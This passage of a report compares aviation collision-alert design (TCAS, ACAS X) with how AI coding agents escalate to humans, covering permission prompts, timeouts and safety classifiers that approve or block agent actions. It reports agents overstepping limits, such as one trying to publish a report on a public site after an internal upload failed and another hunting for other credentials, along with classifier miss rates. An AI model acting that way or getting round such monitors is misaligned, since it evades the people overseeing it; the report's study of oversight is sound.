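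ACAS X also adds penalties to some actions during the flight, after the lookup. A large penalty on "Descend" inhibits that advisory close to the ground. Another penalty stops the system from choosing the same direction as the other aircraft. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X finds each action's worst expected result across all of them and picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

### How does ACAS X time the traffic advisory?

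In the calculation above, ACAS X chooses only among the RAs and "no alert", so it does not choose between a TA and an RA. Katz and colleagues explain in detail how the system selects an RA, but they give only the purpose of the TA.

That leaves two plausible designs. The system could derive the TA from the RA table, for instance by sounding it when the expected cost of silence approaches the cost of an RA. Or engineers could optimise the TA separately, with its own costs for alerting too early or too late. *Traffic alert optimization for airborne collision avoidance systems* (Puntin and Kochenderfer, 2013) treats TA timing as an optimisation problem, but does not establish which design the final system uses. The standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, would settle the question because it sets out the logic as computer code. Until someone checks it, we can't cite ACAS X as an example of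 two stages optimised together.

In the FAA's 2012 concept, the TA keeps the purpose it has in TCAS II, but its timing is harder to get right. TCAS uses the same kind of test for both alerts, with wider limits for the TA. When the RA can wait for better information, a TA set to a fixed time may come well before the RA in one encounter and just before it in another.

Katz and colleagues report that a nine-month evaluation of ACAS Xa in flights across the United States led engineers to update the TA logic, but do not say what was wrong with it. In the simulations of the Washington accident, the ACAS Xa TA came eight seconds earlier than the one the crew heard.

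ACAS Xa can also issue a TA about some aircraft that TCAS II cannot detect. If an aircraft has no working transponder but broadcasts its GPS position on the right frequency, ACAS Xa can issue a TA but not an RA, according to an FAA table that the NTSB reproduces. ACAS Xa can base an RA on a broadcast position only after confirming that position by interrogating the aircraft's transponder. As in TCAS, a TA can use information that is not good enough for an RA.

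### What the simulations found

In FAA studies, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS II and issued 65 per cent fewer alerts. The NTSB, which cites these figures, notes that they come from simulations that run both systems through sets of real-world encounters. No airline has confirmed them in service.

Kochenderfer and colleagues give more detail about an earlier version. They replayed recorded and modelled encounters with each system:

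| Type of encounter | TCAS II alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft intentionally 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | 56% fewer |
| Aircraft intentionally 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | 78% fewer |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | 37% more |

The reported results were 40 per cent fewer alerts overall and a drop of nearly half in the risk ratio, from 0.0896 to 0.0480. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

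The later figures show a smaller gain in safety and a larger cut in alerts. The comparison is rough because the two sets of simulations differed, but the pattern is what one would expect if the designers had traded some of the extra safety for fewer alerts. They spent 15 months on one round of tuning, repeatedly running simulations and adjusting the logic.

A 20 per cent improvement is modest next to what TCAS already does. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft has it. If the improvement means a fifth less remaining risk, ACAS Xa would raise that factor to 10. Crews would notice the change in alerts more easily, since a 65 per cent cut would take European crews from about one RA in 7,000 flight hours to one in 20,000.

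### The system is only as good as its model

The designers did not model parallel approaches explicitly because these carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. As a result, the optimised logic did not treat two aircraft descending side by side as normal, and it alerted more often than TCAS during these approaches. To address this, the designers created ACAS Xo, a mode that applies different alerting criteria to selected aircraft during such procedures and keeps the normal logic for all others.

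Pilots are another source of error. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that earlier work optimised the logic for a pilot who responds to every alert in the same way. Safety can suffer when real pilots respond differently, so they extended the method to uncertain responses. This should help with slow pilots, but European radar data show that crews also respond weakly, and US data show that they comply with some RAs less often than others. A model that gives every RA the same chance of compliance would miss this difference between RAs.

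TCAS also depends on a model, which assumes that aircraft fly straight and pilots respond after exactly five seconds. ACAS X instead considers a range of flight paths and response times, which is an improvement as long as the range includes what actually happens.

### Can anyone check a table that large?

An engineer can read a TCAS rule and judge whether it makes sense, but can't check a table with millions of entries this way, and changing one penalty used to compute the table may alter entries throughout it. The advantage of readable rules is limited, though, because the TCAS rules interact in ways that reading them does not reveal. The NTSB describes the ACAS X models as based on machine learning, but the equipment does not learn in flight. Its table is fixed, so the same inputs still give the same output.

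Engineers test both systems mainly by simulation. They generate encounters from statistical models of how aircraft behave near one another, which they built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. Near-collisions are so rare that random sampling could take billions of encounters, so engineers generate dangerous encounters more often than they would occur by chance and then correct the statistics for the difference.

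*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a more targeted search, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for the system to fail. A random search may never find these cases, though no search can show that all of them have been found.

Formal verification is meant to close that gap with mathematical proof. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* treats an encounter as a game between the two aircraft. Such a proof covers every outcome its assumptions allow, while a simulation covers only the encounters someone has run. The proof no longer applies if a real aircraft breaks those assumptions.

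The size of the tables also complicates verification. Researchers have compressed them into neural networks, which take less memory but only approximate the original. An approximation could be wrong in a few dangerous states, so engineers developed tools to prove properties of the network, such as that it always advises a level aircraft to climb if the other aircraft is level below it. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the tables for drones into a structure of linked yes-or-no tests.

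Flight tests check what a simulation may get wrong, such as the sensors and the pilots' reactions. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests and used them to correct the simulations and find faults. The encounters were too few to measure collision risk, and the pilots had to stay safely apart throughout. The nine-month evaluation that followed was a better test of nuisance alerts, because the pilots met ordinary traffic.

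Lincoln Laboratory helped design ACAS X and also built many of the encounter models used to test it, so outside checks matter. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, validated successive versions of ACAS Xa with its own measures of safety and compatibility with European operations.

### Versions for airliners, drones and helicopters

ACAS X has one basic design, and engineers adapt the sensors, the table and the available instructions to each kind of aircraft:

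| Version | Aircraft | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | The same vertical RAs as TCAS II |
| ACAS Xo | Airliners in selected procedures, such as close parallel approaches | As Xa, with different alerting criteria for chosen traffic |
| ACAS Xu | Large drones | Gentler climbs and descents, and turns |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Gentler climbs and descents, and turns |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Gentler climbs and descents, and turns |

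The FAA's 2012 concept also included ACAS Xp, a cheaper version for light aircraft that would rely on position broadcasts. Katz and colleagues do not describe this version, and they note that light aircraft still lack widely used collision avoidance equipment.

Turns suit drones and helicopters that cannot climb fast enough to follow an airliner's RA. Choosing a turn requires more inputs: distance, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The published description of ACAS Xu lists five horizontal choices, which are a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict".

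Horizontal advisories are also harder to coordinate than vertical ones. In a vertical encounter, one aircraft goes up and the other goes down. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, for instance each to its right, while in an overtake they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the right combination is less obvious. ACAS Xu therefore uses a second optimised table just to choose the message it sends to the other aircraft.

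The FAA's concept allowed for drones that respond to an RA automatically, so the second stage is no longer an alert to a human. Drone pilots have separate three-tier alerts for dealing with traffic before it triggers an RA.

### Approved, but not yet flying

RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS Xa in September 2018. European law still required TCAS II version 7.1, and the NTSB reports that Boeing and Airbus would not fit a system they could not certify for European airspace. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported that a new European regulation took effect on 10 March 2025, and airlines may now use either system. In preparing the change, EASA noted that ACAS Xa was the only version shown to be equivalent to TCAS II for European operations. EUROCONTROL lists the later members of the ACAS X family as not yet approved in Europe.

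Approval of ACAS X has not created demand for it. In 2012, the FAA expected that regulators would not need to require the system because airlines would adopt it for its benefits. When the NTSB published its report on the Washington crash in January 2026, no operational ACAS Xa system existed, no hardware was available for the type of jet involved, and the standard for the helicopter version was still a draft.

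Airlines have little reason to switch quickly from TCAS to ACAS Xa. The FAA stopped approving new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. The NTSB found no rule that requires airlines to switch, and expects that they will have to only if TCAS parts run out. Any airline flying with ACAS Xa by late 2026 would be among the first.

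## How do AI systems call on a human today?

Most AI agents call on a human by stopping to ask, with no advance notice and no deadline. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands or sending messages. The best-documented agents write software. Developers first made these agents ask permission for most actions, but users approved almost everything. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, people let through about six in seven dangerous commands. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI now offer a second AI model that does most of the approving.

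Passing a decision or a problem to a human is usually called escalation. A system's fallback is what it does by itself if nobody responds. The table compares Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex and another coding tool, Qoder.

| What the agent needs | Product | Stages | Time to answer | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for an action | Claude Code | One | No limit | Stays paused |
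| Permission for an action | Qoder | One | 60 seconds by default | The request fails |
| An answer to a question | Claude Code | One | No limit unless the user sets one | Stays paused, or continues with the pre-selected answer |
| An answer to a question | Codex, with a timer | One | Set for the question, for example 60 seconds | The application may settle the question itself |
| An answer to a question | Codex, asynchronous | One | The question stays open | Keeps working |
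| Help after repeated blocks | Claude Code in auto mode | Automatic blocks, then a human | No limit stated | Waits for approval, or shuts down if it has no way to ask |

### Permission prompts

According to Anthropic's guide for developers, when Claude tries to use a tool that no rule has already approved, the agent pauses and the application shows the request to the user. The user can approve the action, approve it with changes, approve all matching actions in future, or refuse and suggest something else. The pause can last indefinitely. If the user may be away for longer than the program can stay running, the developer can save the session, let the program exit and resume it later.

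The application can also notify the user by email, Slack or a message to their phone. But it does so when the agent is already waiting, so the user gets no warning that a decision is coming.

Codex asks less often because it can work within a set boundary without approval. Under the standard settings in OpenAI's documentation from March 2026, it can read and edit files and run commands in its workspace, but it needs approval to edit files outside that workspace or use the network. Users can also set it to reject whole categories of request automatically, so the fallback applies at once and nobody has to answer.

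In Qoder, a request to the user fails if they haven't responded within 60 seconds, although developers can allow longer. This is a cautious fallback, but a user who steps away for two minutes may return to find that the agent could not do what it needed to.

### When nobody answers a question

An agent uses a permission prompt to ask whether it may do something, and a clarifying question to ask what the user wants. In Claude Code, the agent can ask up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, for example about which database to use. In mid-2026, Anthropic changed this feature so that the agent carried on by itself if the user did not answer.

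Thariq, the Anthropic developer who built the question tool and made the change, explained in July 2026 on the programmers' forum Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Other users were now angry that the agent could go ahead without them, and that the company had not listed the change in its release notes. Thariq apologised and said the feature should have been optional. He had not meant the questions as a safety gate, but recognised that some users had come to rely on them as one.

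By the time Tsukuboshi (2026) wrote *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Anthropic had gone back to making Claude Code wait for the user's answer by default. Tsukuboshi reports that users who want a time limit can choose 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. When the time runs out, the agent takes the pre-selected option.

Stopping to ask and guessing can both waste hours. One user who replied to Thariq had left the agent on a project that should have taken hours, and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. An agent that guesses would have kept going, but it might have spent those hours building on the wrong answer.

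Cursor, another coding tool, has also moved away from a timeout. In a thread on its forum, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user describes three tests in which questions timed out. In one, the user had started typing an answer, and in another they had selected one but not yet pressed "Continue". A timer that doesn't account for this activity can override somebody who is still answering. Cursor said in the thread in June 2026 that it had removed the automatic skip and that questions would now stay open as long as necessary.

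Codex can attach a timer to a question, and when the timer runs out, the application may resolve the question without the user. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes a case with a 60-second timer and explains how to remove it.

A newer Codex feature lets an agent post a question and keep working while the question is open, so it can put off choosing between waiting and guessing. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renames part of a program and needs to know whether the old name should still work. The feature helps only if the agent has other work that does not depend on the answer. Otherwise it must still wait or guess, and a late answer may mean undoing what it has done since asking.

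### A model that approves in place of the user

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would replace most permission prompts for individual and team subscribers. In October the company said it would extend the arrangement to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions are checked before they run. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits inside the project, because the user can review them afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them.

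The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is designed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information with more careful reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve an action.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, and it can also ask the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user got a prompt about what to do next.

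After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls on the user. If the program has no way to reach a user, it shuts down.

This is the closest of these mechanisms to a staged alert, but the user doesn't hear about the first stage while there is still time to prepare. The rule also counts blocks regardless of how serious they are, so three attempts at something fairly minor will bring in the user, but one attempt to destroy a database may not if the agent then moves on to something else.

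False alarms alone should rarely trigger the rule. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. At that rate, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 false blocks. It could reach three in a row much sooner, because the classifier may block a retry for the same reason.

Some actions need more than a click from the user. For example, the classifier never approves sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

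OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex called auto-review. It checks for serious or hard-to-reverse harm, but allows some risky actions if the user has explicitly asked for them. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution without a human in more than half of the cases where auto-review refused an action.

### How carefully do people check?

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they give a plan more thought than a single command. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a change.

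The company's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring, and approving the command did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier. The full breakdown follows from the published totals:

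| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Asking a person as well would have added little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

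Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that frequent requests wear down attention, which is also the FAA's concern about nuisance alerts. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people miss. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. The experiment tested people answering routine prompts, so it doesn't show how well users would do if the system called on them only rarely, after the classifier had flagged something.

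Data from real use point the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. These data are harder to interpret because users chose which mode to work in, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

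Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, auto mode's classifier missed 17 per cent. Anthropic conceded that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

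Many users had already stopped checking each action. By June 2026, 62 per cent had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For these users, the classifier adds review where there was none.

### Watching and interrupting

Users can also let the agent work and interrupt if they see something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how Claude Code users did this in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40 per cent.

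Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

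Anthropic takes these trends to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring its work instead of approving each step. It acknowledges that they may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so.

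Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a human to approve every action. This approach works only if someone is watching and the action can be stopped or undone. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' own applications, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. That figure is an upper limit because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a human who wasn't there.

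Human involvement was also less common in harder work, appearing in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Harder tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more of a person's time.

People still step in often when agents work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't distinguish between a researcher noticing a mistake and a researcher answering the agent's question, so it can't show how often the agents called for help.

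Researchers also have less time for each agent than they used to. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Even if the researchers had done nothing else, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention.

### Reviewing finished work

An agent can also hand over its work when it finishes. In software, it usually does this with a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can check before it becomes part of the main program. Engineers at Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, run agents overnight and review the pull requests in the morning.

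*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

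| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Since the total number of pull requests more than tripled, the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold. Nearly all of the fall in human review came from reviews with written comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

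Developers usually merged changes even when people had no time to review them. The share of pull requests merged into the main program fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and automated review replaced much of the missing human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects that nobody has found, and they are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and the review figures show a trend there without a comparison group.

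*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, and describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a dispute over whether people should review code at all. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while other developers insist that a person must stay accountable for every change.

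### Do agents ask at the right moments?

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it does on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude can to some extent recognise its own uncertainty. It cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect when it asks.

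Most of these stops are not about danger. When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

Usage data cover only the questions an agent did ask. Anthropic's log of incidents includes some cases where an agent should have asked but didn't. In one, an agent could not log in to a service and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

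The classifier makes a related mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, which suggests that authorisation is harder to judge than danger. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's tests also show that reducing needless interruptions can mean missing more dangerous actions. The classifier's quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped. The slower second check cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. If a person had received every request that the quick check flagged, they would have had the chance to stop more of the dangerous actions, but would also have faced about 20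 times as many false alarms.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic's usage study does not compare Claude with a model that lacks this training, so it can't show how much the training helps. To measure that, an experiment would have to use tasks where the researchers already know which information is missing, and count the necessary questions the agent fails to ask and the needless ones it asks.

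### Requests that do not say how urgent they are

These products sort actions mainly by how much harm they could do, whereas cockpit systems rank alerts by how soon the crew must respond. None of the mechanisms in the first table shows the user how urgent the request is. A timer sets a limit, but not necessarily at the point when an answer would be too late to be useful.

Codex's asynchronous questions come closest to a lower-ranked alert. An agent that can keep working after posting some questions but must stop for others in effect separates the questions that can wait from the rest. This distinction would be more useful if the user could see it and could also see when the agent will have to choose for itself.

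Some users tell the agent when they will be available. One who replied to Thariq will say, for example, that they are going to make dinner and will be away for two hours, and give the agent work to do in the meantime. At other times they tell it to report back before making structural changes. The user says this works fairly well. However, they have to remember to tell the agent each time.

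## Which parts of the aviation scheme carry over to AI?

Three parts of the aviation scheme carry over to AI agents with modest changes: ranking alerts by the time left to respond, deciding beforehand which command takes priority, and measuring how people respond. A preparatory first alert is useful only if the decision can be foreseen early enough. The second alert's single command carries over least well, because a pilot must obey it, whereas an agent's supervisor must use judgement.

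There seems to be no published test of a two-stage alert on people who supervise AI agents. Any conclusion about what carries over therefore rests on analogy with aviation, though writers on AI have made some of the same points, and experiments on drivers are relevant to others.

### Ranking by time left

Published rules for when an agent should call a human tend to leave out time. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, uses low confidence, irreversible side effects, and loops or exhausted step limits as triggers. A person who receives two such requests can see why each agent stopped, but not how soon each one needs an answer.

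A cockpit-style rank would show how soon a person needs to respond. A request to delete a database could rank as an advisory if the agent will hold the deletion until somebody answers. A question about a discount code could rank higher if the sale opens in five minutes.

The same example shows the problem with ranking requests by time alone. Cockpit designers can mostly leave severity out, probably because the most urgent alerts all concern the same aircraft and the same lives. An agent's requests range from trivial to ruinous, and a supervisor who always takes the nearest deadline first may spend the afternoon on discount codes while more serious requests wait. Industrial plants also have alarms of very different severity, and *Alarm Priority*, a definition from the equipment users' association EEMUA, combines severity with response time.

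The severity of an agent's request depends on how bad the fallback would be if no human responds in time. If the deadline can pass harmlessly, the request shouldn't count as urgent, however soon the deadline comes.

### A first alert that prepares

The best evidence for a preparatory alert comes from automated cars, which issue a take-over request when the driver must resume control. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reviews research showing that drivers generally benefit from an earlier alert but need time to process an explanation. In one study, drivers took hold of the steering wheel significantly later if the explanation came with the request. In another, people generally preferred receiving an explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and a request 15 seconds before it to receiving both at once or having no early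 alert.

An agent could likewise explain a decision to the user well before it needs an answer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a plan preview, which shows the user the intended workflow before any consequential step begins. A preview would become a first alert if it also showed when that step would happen.

Industrial practice offers an argument against alerts that require no response. ISA-18.2, a standard for alarms in industrial plants, defines an alarm as a sign of a condition "requiring a response", according to Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*. A purely preparatory message would not qualify. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's alarm standard has a separate category, the "alert", for time-dependent information about a trend that may develop if the operator does nothing. The FAA also counts a search for information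 as a response. An agent's first alert should therefore give the person a small task, such as reading the plan or checking that they have the right access, since an alert that gives them nothing to prepare only interrupts them.

The ban on acting early does not carry over to AI. Pilots must wait after a traffic advisory because an early manoeuvre can create a conflict. A supervisor who already understands the agent's planned step can usually decide at once, which makes the second alert unnecessary. The decision should cover only the step as described, because the agent may change its plan before reaching it.

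Longer notice may also make people slower to respond. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. By that estimate, each extra second adds only 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to the safety margin. Nobody has shown whether the same proportion holds for people who have minutes or hours of warning.

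### A second alert that names one action

A resolution advisory saves the crew from diagnosing the problem, and industrial alarms are designed to do something similar. According to Control Engineering, each alarm should ideally come with a priority, a possible cause and a recommended response. Under guidance that ISA (2024) summarises, engineers determine each alarm's threshold, consequence, priority and operator action in advance, when nobody is in a hurry.

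The aviation scheme is difficult to apply directly to AI because the roles are reversed. TCAS can calculate a safe direction better than the pilots can, so they should obey it. An agent calls a person because that person has information the agent lacks, or has the authority to decide. If the person always followed the agent's recommendation, the agent would have no reason to call.

A single recommendation can also weaken the human judgement the agent is asking for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. They suggest having people record their own view first and, before consequential actions, offering them alternatives instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

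The recommendation may also be wrong. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested an AI agent with 23 pilots in simulations of real fatal accidents. Sparing, proactive alerts greatly improved safety, but a naive version of the system could cause more fatal accidents because the language model hallucinated.

Two stages offer a way round this. The first alert can set out the alternatives while the person has time to compare them. The second can then recommend one action, preferably one that is easy to reverse, such as "Keep the old copy". The person can agree to that without trusting the rest of the agent's reasoning. If every option is irreversible, the second alert should give the consequences of each instead of recommending one.

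*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design with several of these elements. The approver receives the objective, plan, predicted side effects, risk, confidence, alternatives and a deadline. If the deadline passes, the system follows a safe default that the organisation's policy defines in advance.

### A priority agreed beforehand

Over Überlingen, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, which led to a fatal collision. Two agents that share a database could fail in the same way. Suppose a user tells one agent to finish a change while an administrator tells the other to undo it. Both instructions are legitimate, but following both may leave the data in a worse state than following either one alone.

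Somebody therefore has to set one rule for all the agents involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a related responsibility to the operator of the layer that coordinates the agents. That operator should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain when agents delegate work or cross organisational boundaries.

The Electric Elves, an early system described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), were software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group in California. Users could set some priorities in advance through "safety constraints", which forbade or required certain actions regardless of what the assistant calculated was best. These constraints settled conflicts between a user and an assistant, but not between two users.

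A supervisor's instruction should usually override an AI agent's choice, which is the opposite of aviation's order of priority. A resolution advisory overrides a human controller because TCAS is better placed to choose, but few agents have a comparable advantage over their supervisors. Under a simple rule, a stop from any authorised person or monitor would override permission from anyone else until a named person lifts it.

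Stopping an agent can do damage, for example halfway through a money transfer. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and a stop command for an agent needs a similar exception. "Stop" should mean going to the nearest safe state, which may take one or two more steps.

### Measuring how people respond

Radar records let researchers compare a crew's response with the one TCAS assumes. An AI agent's software can log every request to a human and every answer, so the data should be easier to collect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery, rather than only check that an approval button exists.

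The measures need a different interpretation for AI, though. Following a resolution advisory is nearly always correct, so the compliance rate shows how well crews perform. A high approval rate for an agent's requests could mean that the agent is good or that the people approving them aren't paying attention.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. If reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or take no longer when the work gets more complex, attention may be fading. Planted errors are a more direct test, because the organisers know the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of the goal.

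Teams also need to know how quickly people respond to decide how early to send an alert, and they can't safely use figures from other settings. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of drivers taking back control. The mean time in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Response times for people on call probably vary at least as much, and a team has to plan for the slow responses, including those at night.

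### How early must an agent call?

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, and in 40 minutes it will irreversibly delete the old copy. The person on call answers within 25 minutes in 95 per cent of cases, then needs 8 minutes to understand the situation and 2 to act. The notice must cover all of this:

notice ≥ time to answer + time to understand + time to act = 25 + 8 + 2 = 35 minutes

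The first alert must therefore come at least 35 minutes before the deletion. The agent gains nothing by waiting, so it sends the alert at once:

| Minutes left | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40 | First alert, with the planned deletion, its time, the options and the fallback |
| 15 | Latest answer in 95% of cases |
| 7 | A person who answered that late now understands the situation |
| 5 | That person has acted. If nobody has decided, the second alert asks: "Keep the old copy?" |
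| 0 | If there is still no answer, the agent keeps the old copy and reports that it has done so |

The second alert must include a specific action to take, because someone who first looks at the problem with five minutes left doesn't have the eight minutes needed to understand it. They still have time to keep the old copy, which takes two minutes.

One person in 20 takes longer than 25 minutes to answer, so the fallback is a normal part of the design. The first alert has to state what will happen if the person does nothing.

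Now suppose the agent foresees the deletion only 15 minutes ahead. Understanding and acting take 10 minutes, so the person has to answer within 5. To estimate how often that happens, assume that someone who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The 95 per cent figure then gives these results:

| Notice (minutes) | Answer in time to understand and act | Answer in time to act on a ready decision |
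|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 99% |
| 35 | 95% | 98% |
| 15 | 45% | 79% |

With 15 minutes' notice, more than half of the people on call cannot make an informed decision in time. If the alert sets out the decision for them, more can respond in time, but many would have to choose without understanding the situation, and about one in five would still be too late. Fifteen minutes also leaves no time for a separate preparatory stage, so the agent should send a single alert that sets out the decision. Similarly, TCAS issues a resolution advisory without a preceding traffic advisory when an encounter develops too fast.

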